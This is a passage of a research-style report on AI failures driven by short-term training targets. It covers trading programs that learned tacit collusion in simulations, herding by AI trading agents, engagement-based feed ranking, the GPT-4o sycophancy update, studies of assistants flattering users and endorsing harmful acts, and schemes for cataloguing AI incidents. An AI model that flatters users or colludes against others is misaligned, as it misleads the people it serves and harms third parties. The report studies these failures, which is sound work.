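In the simulations, the programs earned more than competitive profits by two routes. One appeared when other people's random trading was light, so that prices revealed roughly how aggressively the programs had traded. The programs learned to trade cautiously, and if the price moved much further than cautious trading would explain, both traded aggressively for the next period or two before returning to caution. Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period. It gained immediately, but both programs then traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the programs could see the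 last price, profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's profits. The extra profits vanished when the researchers hid that price.

Heavy random trading makes prices too noisy for punishment to work. The programs still became cautious because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose that against a cautious rival, a cautious trade always earns 2, while an aggressive trade is equally likely to earn 13 or lose 7, an average gain of 3. After a run of losses, a program may estimate that aggressive trades earn less than 2 and stop making them, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. A program that overestimates aggressive trades after a run of gains keeps making them, and the results bring its estimate back towards 3.

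When both programs make this error, they trade less aggressively and earn more than they would as competent rivals. By the definitions used for the hospital tool, a program that misjudges its own best trade has a capability failure, even though in this case the failure increases its owner's profit.

The reviewers in the 100-day example trusted the strategy too much because they had not yet seen the rare loss. These programs, by contrast, undervalue aggressive trading after a few losses.

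Dou and colleagues varied *γ* from 0.05 to 0.95 and found that higher values increased collusion through punishment and made little difference to artificial stupidity, so short horizons do not cause either kind of collusion. Punishment deters a program only if it gives enough weight to future profits. Suppose cheating gains 2 now and loses 1 in each of the next three periods. When *γ* is 0.95, those losses count as 2.71, which outweighs the gain. When *γ* is 0.5, they count as only 0.88, so cheating is profitable. A regulator who made traders' software more far-sighted could therefore increase collusion through punishment.

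The collusion hurts other people in the market. Prices reflect the true value of assets less accurately, and liquidity falls. In the simulation with light random trading, the two programs earned about 54 each and other investors lost about 108. If the programs had earned only competitive profits, those investors would still have lost about 98, because the programs had more information than they did. Collusion therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the loss.

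Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. His objection is especially strong for artificial stupidity, where neither program responds to the other's behaviour, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on pricing would not have called that collusion. But other investors lose the same amount of money whatever the behaviour is called, and a competition authority will find no incriminating messages if it searches for them.

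A better reason for caution is that the simulation differs from a real market. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and Dou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They reply that hedge funds also train software in simulated markets before using it with real money. Collusion tended to fall as the number of programs rose from two to nine.

Newer methods can learn much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two firms whose programs set prices for goods, and found that they could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of runs, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. They maximised their average reward without discounting future rewards, so an objective that neglected the future cannot explain the result. However, retail pricing is simpler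 than a securities market, and the simulated firms faced no random changes in demand.

Dou and Goldstein have since studied trading programs that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), such programs could coordinate to manipulate *positive-feedback investors*, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. This is another way that looking further ahead could make a trader more harmful to others.

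### Herding and language-model agents

Central banks worry more about *herding*, in which many programs do the same thing at once. *Agents* built on language models can plan and carry out a series of actions, such as reading the news, choosing an investment and placing an order. If many firms use the same few models, their agents may react to news in the same way.

Markets can produce good prices from individually poor judgements, but only if the errors are largely independent, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. Suppose each of *n* traders misjudges a share's value by a typical amount *σ*, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is *c*. The typical error of their average is then

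*σ* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

If 100 traders make estimates with a typical error of $10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates is off by about $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about $7.10, and increasing the number of traders to 10,000 would barely improve it. Competition among agents that use the same model may therefore correct few of the mistakes they have in common.

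In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*, that AI agents that respond alike could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from what their makers or the public wanted. She also said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. They are also considering whether markets need a "kill switch" to stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown.

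The warnings became more frequent that autumn. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data pose a risk, and that agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The Bank of England's committee also examined how agents at different institutions might interact (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

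Hall had told members of Parliament a year earlier that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That statement is compatible with his later one about what might happen, because it described only the present. Politicians on the Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly. The Bank rejected the charge and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

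In her speech, Breeden mentions a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, which the Financial Stability Board, a body that brings together financial authorities from many countries, opened in June. The consultation shows that regulators want firms to prepare, but it is not evidence that agents have disrupted a market.

AI might also reduce herding by improving risk management and making investment strategies more personalised, according to a Bank of England paper described in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. This depends on how varied the models and their instructions are. The same model may give different advice to two investors with different ages and incomes, but it could still misread the same piece of news for both.

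Herding and short time horizons are separate problems, since agents investing for a retirement 30 years away would still all buy the wrong share if they shared the same error. But the two can combine. When prices fall, a market needs buyers who will hold for more than a few seconds, as Gensler's account of the flash crash illustrates. If every firm programs its agents to limit today's loss, the agents may all sell together, and few will be free to wait for a recovery.

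### How much of the charge rests on observed harm

There is little evidence that AI makes finance short-sighted. The flash crash did damage, but the program followed a fixed rule. Zillow lost money, but its forecasts and its growth were more clearly at fault than its time horizon. The trading programs of Dou and colleagues did learn, but in a simulated market, and a longer time horizon increased one form of collusion. The central banks have described plausible dangers and started experiments, but they have not identified a market crisis caused by language-model agents.

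Counts of AI incidents can overstate the damage AI has done. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. It has an entry for Breeden's speech warning about AI trading agents, because such agents could plausibly lead to significant harm (OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026)). Listing hazards is reasonable, but a count of all the entries would include warnings as well as actual damage.

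The lack of observed cases is only partly reassuring. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, and programs that learn to hold back leave no record of an agreement. An outsider would see only slightly worse prices, which could have many other causes. Herding would be easier to notice in a crash, but investigators would still need to know which models the firms used and with what instructions. The low-risk uses that Breeden describes are a simpler explanation for the lack of cases up to mid-2026, but that explanation will weaken if firms let agents trade more freely.

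### Who sets the horizon

Defenders of the software argue that people set its time horizon. They say that investors want good results this quarter, firms pay bonuses on this year's profit, and a program does what its owners reward. The argument is partly true by definition, since a designer chooses the discount factor and a manager chooses the length of the review. Barton's remark about volatile earnings also fits the argument.

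The losing strategy from the 100-day reviews shows how pay can cause the problem without any software. Suppose a trader receives 10 per cent of the profit at each 100-day review and pays nothing towards a loss. The strategy earns the trader a bonus of 10 in nine reviews out of ten. On average, the trader earns about 9 per review, while the firm loses about 100 before paying the bonus. Even a trader who understands the odds perfectly gains from the strategy. A program rewarded with that bonus would also learn to choose it, and the pay formula would be at fault.

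Reviewing the strategy less often reduces this incentive but does not remove it. If the firm instead reviewed the strategy once every 1,000 days, the trader's expected bonus over that time would fall from about 90 to about 37. It would stay above zero because the trader shares in the profits but not the losses. To remove the incentive, the firm would have to take back earlier bonuses after a loss or make the trader bear part of the loss.

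Software can also do things its owners did not reward. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, no owner asked for punishments or wanted a program that misjudged aggressive trades. Both emerged from learning, and the owners would have had trouble predicting them from the reward alone. Software can also carry out a bad instruction faster and more literally than a person. A human trader told in 2010 to sell 9 per cent of the trading volume might have stopped and called a manager when prices collapsed.

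A direct test would compare firms that use similar trading software but have different pay schemes or reporting periods. If the owners set the time horizon, firms that base pay on five-year results should take fewer risks of rare, large losses than firms that base it on quarterly results. The study would need several years of records because a shorter period may include none of these losses, which is also why a 100-day review cannot expose the losing strategy.

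## User approval and engagement as training targets

Consumer products provide more direct evidence than trading about learned systems with short-term targets. Social media companies and makers of AI assistants train software on reactions that arrive within seconds, such as a click or a thumbs-up, and researchers can ask the same people what they think of the results. If someone later regrets an evening of angry posts, the company may never find out, so its measure of success has a short time horizon.

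Economists call the preferences people show through their behaviour *revealed preferences* and the ones they report *stated preferences*. A person who stops to read an insulting post reveals a preference for it, but might say no if asked whether they want more. What people endorse on reflection may differ from both. Survey answers probably match this better than clicks do, though someone who answers quickly has not reflected much.

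### How engagement ranking works

An *engagement-based* ranking predicts how likely a user is to react to each post and puts the posts with the highest scores first. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten types of reaction, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In simplified form, a post's score is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

where each *p* is the predicted probability of one type of reaction and each *w* is the weight the company gives it. Twitter, now called X, gives a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

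Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. The same user has a 2 per cent chance of liking an insulting political post and, because they may want to argue, a 2 per cent chance of replying. If the ranking gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135, or about 0.24, and the insulting post scores 0.02 + 0.54, or 0.56. The insulting post ranks first, even though the predicted chances are all accurate. With equal weights of 1, the photo would rank first, by 0.105 to 0.04.

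### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how this kind of ranking affected real timelines. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, which make up the *chronological* timeline. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order, without seeing them on Twitter first. The chronological timeline already reflects whom people choose to follow, so a difference between the two sets is not simply the result of following angry accounts.

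The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological timelines varied from user to user. The figure for happiness about political tweets comes from a preprint of the same study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
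| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | −0.02* |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

*Not statistically significant.

The engagement timeline also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations), and its tweets left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents (0.17).

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, which made them happier as well as angrier. The ranking failed on politics, where it chose much angrier tweets that people wanted less, though the difference in what they wanted was modest. On a scale where 1 means a reader wants such tweets and 0 means indifference, the average for political tweets fell from 0.52 to 0.47, the same drop as if readers had gone from wanting one tweet in 20 to being indifferent to it.

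The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit recorded only what the ranking algorithm selected at particular moments. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigning American users in 2023 to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, so the result may not apply to other platforms. A change of opinion is not in itself harmful, but a company that looked only at engagement would miss it.

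### Replies to posts people oppose

In late 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts. They then compared the two on a scale from −1 (opposite order of importance) to 1 (identical order). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). The values that X's ranking promoted were slightly opposed to users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

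People's likes and reposts matched their values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If Democrats often reply to posts they oppose, and the ranking counts each reply as interest in similar posts, it will show them more posts they oppose. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence on replies is limited. The researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 7 per cent of reactions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

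### Engagement as evidence of value

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that people's behaviour is often better evidence of what they want than their words. Someone may tell a researcher that they want serious news and then spend the evening enjoying cat videos. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, and participants in the audit preferred the posts it selected overall.

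Engagement is evidence of value, but it does not show why a user reacted. A reply that thanks the author counts the same as one that calls the author a liar. A ranking system can correctly predict that a user will reply to a post and still be a poor guide to what that user wants to read.

Companies can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven platforms who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked or shared posts. If that holds more widely, some of the hostility in feeds doesn't benefit the company either. But advertising pays for most social media, so a company has little reason to adopt a ranking that people prefer if it makes them spend less time on the site.

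Stated preferences also have a drawback. Milli and colleagues built each person a new timeline from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who choose their own tweets may therefore see less anger but also few opposing views.

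The pool held only 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have included few polite tweets from the other side. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. It also meant that the researchers, rather than the users, decided that hostility was bad.

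### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An AI assistant trained on approval can write whatever its user likes to hear, while a ranking system can only choose among posts that people have written. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

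OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer based on several *reward signals*. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

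New weights can change what a model learns. Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the candid answer until user ratings count for more than a third of the total. Raising their weight above that point is enough to make the model start flattering people, even if neither signal changes.

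OpenAI's tests before release looked good. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI recorded their ratings, choices between answers and usage. These users seemed to like the update, but this was weak reassurance because the trial measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded.

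Some of the employees who try out each model before release said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

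OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second account, it announced tests for sycophancy in its release process and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. This policy would give testers' unease more influence over future releases.

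Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes the explanation in the second as an early assessment. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the new signal, so the accounts cannot show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

There is other evidence that ratings can reward the wrong answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion of persecution. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

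Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded only their earlier opinion. But most of the harm in the data is potential, because the researchers could seldom see what people did after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

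### How often assistants flatter

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, although forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions in another set, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

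The Reddit figure doesn't separate flattery from honest disagreement, since a model that judged disputes at random would side with the poster half the time. A clearer test would describe the same dispute from each person's side and count how often the model agreed with both.

Results also depend heavily on what a test counts as sycophancy. *SycEval* mainly measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, while *ELEPHANT* measures whether it protects the user's self-image. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on *SycEval* and the least on *ELEPHANT*, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). A buyer who wants a candid assistant therefore needs to check which kind of sycophancy a test measured. In an experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average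 when a user asked only "are you sure?". That question contains no new information, so the changes reflect either sycophancy or uncertainty about the original answers.

### Effects on users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a critical assistant. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic one were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and, in both the real and imagined conflicts, were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use that assistant again.

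These experiments compared flattery with criticism. They did not include people who thought about their quarrel without an assistant, so they cannot show whether using an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than using none.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted an AI assistant while others decided without one. The assistant gave 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, the final decisions of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the assistant than without it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected them to move further apart.

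The likely reason is that the advice also contained useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the assistant were more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the assistant to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people still did not move further apart than those who had no advice. The two sets of experiments are compatible because a flattering assistant can still give an investor useful information about investments, but an assistant given only one side of a quarrel has no facts about the other side.

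Two studies give different impressions of whether users want more flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an assistant that took their side to one that criticised them, and the researchers warn that companies therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an ordinary assistant, which was already fairly sycophantic, more useful and enjoyable than an even more sycophantic one. Among 102 other models, newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones. Users may want some reassurance but dislike obvious flattery, in which case training on their approval would tend to increase sycophancy only to a moderate level.

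## Specification failure or deployment failure: how the cases are classified

Either giving users' ratings less weight or testing for sycophancy before release might have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore blame different things, one the model's training target and the other OpenAI's testing. Editors who catalogue AI failures face this kind of choice hundreds of times, usually with less information than OpenAI published.

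### The main catalogues

Human editors at the AI Incident Database group news stories, court allegations and other public documents into numbered incidents. The editors include any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). A number can refer to a single event or a pattern. Robert Dillon's wrongful arrest in Florida is Incident 1545, while Incident 59 covers gender bias in Google Translate, which may have affected many users.

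The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects entries automatically from the news and held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. In one recent entry, Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes. Others cover job cuts at the airline Qantas and lobbying by Microsoft against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. The monitor is so much larger partly because it includes events that have not yet harmed anyone.

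The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, divide such schemes into those that classify causes and those that classify harms, and report that none covers the whole database.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), classifies technical causes. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and infers what technology the system probably used and, from that, what probably went wrong. Each label is either "known" or "potential". The first 41 incidents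 averaged 3.78 technical causes each, and 51 per cent of all labels were potential.

This is a sensible way to use thin news reports, but the labels are not independent, since a mistake about one translation system can influence the labels for the next. The most common known cause on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is generalisation failure, which roughly means that a system did badly on inputs unlike its training data. It has 68 incidents, and distributional bias has 39. The page does not list a wrong objective among the leading causes.

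*Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, presents a framework that separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. An arrest over a bad translation and an arrest over a false face match would probably get similar labels, although they need different remedies. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents classified under the GMF scheme and 214 under the CSET scheme when the database held just over 750.

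A third scheme, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers more incidents because software does the classifying. Its causal part records who or what caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and when it arose. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives these counts for 988 incidents:

| Field | Most common value | Second | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
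| Entity | AI, 699 | Human, 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional, 560 | Intentional, 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment, 958 | Before deployment, 22 | 8 |

Public reports usually describe harm from a product already in use, and the software apparently dates each incident by when the harm occurred, so the last row does not show that 97 per cent of incidents are deployment failures. For example, the developers of the health-cost algorithm chose its target before any hospital used it, but patients lost their places afterwards.

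### Schemes that come close to the distinction

An early CSET scheme does have a category for specification. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page covers about 100 incidents, of which 45 are labelled "specification", 35 "robustness" and 16 "assurance", while 22 have an unclear cause. These add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several labels.

The categories "specification" and "robustness" are broader than specification failure and deployment failure. "Specification" covers any system whose behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator, including one that had the right objective but was too weak to achieve it. The figure of 45 is therefore not a count of wrong objectives. "Robustness" covers unsafe behaviour that results from a system's surroundings or inputs. It would include both the bed tool on the children's ward, which is a deployment failure,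 and the tool that ranked patients badly because half the readings were missing, which is a capability failure.

*How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) sorts 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 into six types. "Value misalignment" sounds like specification failure, while "situational unresponsiveness" and "agency oversight" sound closer to deployment failure. The other three are malfunction, misuse and algorithmic bias. It is hard to infer the cause from the bias label, because bias can come from the system's target, its data or the setting where it is used.

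New reporting forms may eventually provide better information. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's proposed form separates direct causes from contributing factors. It has categories for overreliance, human error and intentional misuse, and lets people describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The European Commission's form initially requires only a short account of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report.

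### Studies of incident sets

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of generative AI incidents, meaning those involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both compiled by hand. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. An incident could have more than one failure.

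| Stage of the failure | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problems with collecting and using data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6) |

Malicious use accounts for 40 per cent of the incidents, which helps explain why most failures seem at first to come from deployment. Much of it involves faked images, voices or videos of real people. Improper use, the category closest to deployment failure, has only 23 incidents. In these, someone uses AI for work that needs professional training or standards and does not check the result properly. None of the study's 14 types of failure is a wrong objective, so a model that learned to flatter people would have to be classified as another type.

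Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when a report did not show whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

A larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), starts from the idea that many prominent AI failures result from systemic weaknesses in how organisations build, deploy and oversee AI. The researchers collected 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three repositories. They used a language model to extract the actions people took after each incident, and classified 6,893 entries by these responses.

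The classification adds new types of response, such as lawsuits, withdrawing a feature, paying compensation and denying responsibility, to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. The new types made up 37 per cent of the labels for the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 42 per cent for the OECD monitor. At least three-quarters of the classified entries in each repository had one or more of them.

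These figures cover what happened after failures, so they do not show how many failures had systemic causes. A response is often only a weak clue to the cause. For example, OpenAI ended the worst of GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, which would have worked whichever part of the update was at fault. Nearly three-quarters of the entries came from the OECD monitor, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove duplicates across repositories.

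Engineers' own records give much better evidence of causes. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 failures, all with a documented root cause, in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Two researchers sorted the failures into 23 types. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but only after they had reconciled some of their differences.

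A failure was included only if it visibly affected users or triggered an alert to an on-call engineer. The health-cost algorithm's failure could easily have gone unnoticed under this rule, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately and a patient who never received a place would have had no error message to report.

### Limits of the catalogues

The entries in a catalogue depend on what journalists report and what editors look for. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos during an election in Kosovo, searched older local coverage, and added a cluster of incidents. He warns that the cluster doesn't measure how often such incidents happen there. Booth (2026) says that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses a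 snapshot of 1,365 records and treats them as a sample of publicly visible failures rather than a complete count.

This sampling probably hides specification failures more than deployment failures. An arrest has a date and a victim who can talk to a reporter. A system with the wrong target may make thousands of people slightly worse off, and researchers needed unusual access to patients' records to detect one such case in healthcare. Li and colleagues point out that harms that build up over time rarely appear in databases of single events. Suppose there are 100 harmful cases of each kind, and reporters discover 30 of the deployment failures but only 5 of the specification failures. Deployment failures would then make up 86 per cent of the catalogue, although they were only half of all cases.

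The public may learn of an incident without learning its cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need records such as a program's activity logs and written reasoning, which public databases usually lack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four catalogues and finds that only the AI Incident Database has fields for how an agent failed, and those are optional. Better access would not answer every question because, as Paeth and colleagues note, developers may not have kept the relevant records, or someone may have destroyed them.

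Annotators can also disagree about the same documents. In a small trial described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers read reports of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under European law, again on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People may not disagree as much about causes, and MIT's causal scheme was the easiest for the language models in the trial. But the trial did not test judgments about whether a target or a setting was to blame, which are harder to make than judgments about whether harm was intentional.

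The catalogues also don't count the times a system worked, so the 37 incidents the GMF page lists for autonomous driving and the 24 for face recognition don't show which use is riskier. British police run hundreds of thousands of retrospective face searches a year. One wrongful arrest among those searches would mean a far lower rate of wrongful arrest than one among 1,000 searches by a small American force, but each would add one incident to the database.

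### A test that changes one link

A case can be classified by going back to the chain from purpose to result:

1. Describe each link as it was, from the target and the data to the operating settings and the people.
2. Replace one link with something the people responsible could have chosen at the time, and keep everything else the same.
3. Ask whether the harm would have disappeared, or how much smaller it would have been.

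A case is a specification failure if changing the target removes the harm. It is a capability failure if better data or a better model removes the harm, and a deployment failure if changing the settings, the procedure or the place where people use the system removes it.

The replacement has to be realistic, since a perfect model would prevent almost any harm. It also has to serve the original purpose, or switching the system off would count as a fix in every case. Better testing before release is not a separate category. For example, a sycophancy test would have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI would still have had to change the training to remove it.

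The table applies the test to seven cases. For each it gives the most direct change, though other changes might also have worked.

| Case | Change that would have prevented or reduced the harm | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation arrest | An officer who reads Arabic checks the post before the arrest | People | Deployment failure |
| British police database | Police keep the higher threshold they adopted in September 2024 | Operating settings | Deployment failure |
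| Health-cost algorithm | Developers train it to predict illness as well as cost | Target | Specification failure |
| nH Predict, if the allegations are true | Managers do not tie staff to the forecast length of stay | Operating settings | Deployment failure |
| WISeR | Medicare pays contractors for the cost of reviews, not a share of savings | Target, in the contract | Specification failure |
| Flash crash | The selling rule takes account of price and time | Target | Specification failure |
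| GPT-4o update | OpenAI leaves users' ratings out of the reward or gives them less weight | Target | Specification failure |

The evidence for these answers varies greatly. Paeth and colleagues point out that any claim about what an AI system caused is a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The health-cost case comes closest to such an observation, because the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the target, and the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent could come from the target's continued use of cost, or from another link.

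Nobody could rerun the flash crash to confirm the test's answer. The fund group's earlier sale, which was slower and took account of price and time, supports that answer but doesn't prove it, because market conditions differed between the two sales. For nH Predict, the test's answer depends on the plaintiffs being right.

The WISeR answer covers only part of the harm. Paying contractors for their costs would remove their reason to refuse useful treatment, though nobody has yet shown that they refused any. It would not have prevented the delays, which count as a deployment failure because they call for a different change, such as starting later with working systems.

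### When several changes would have been enough
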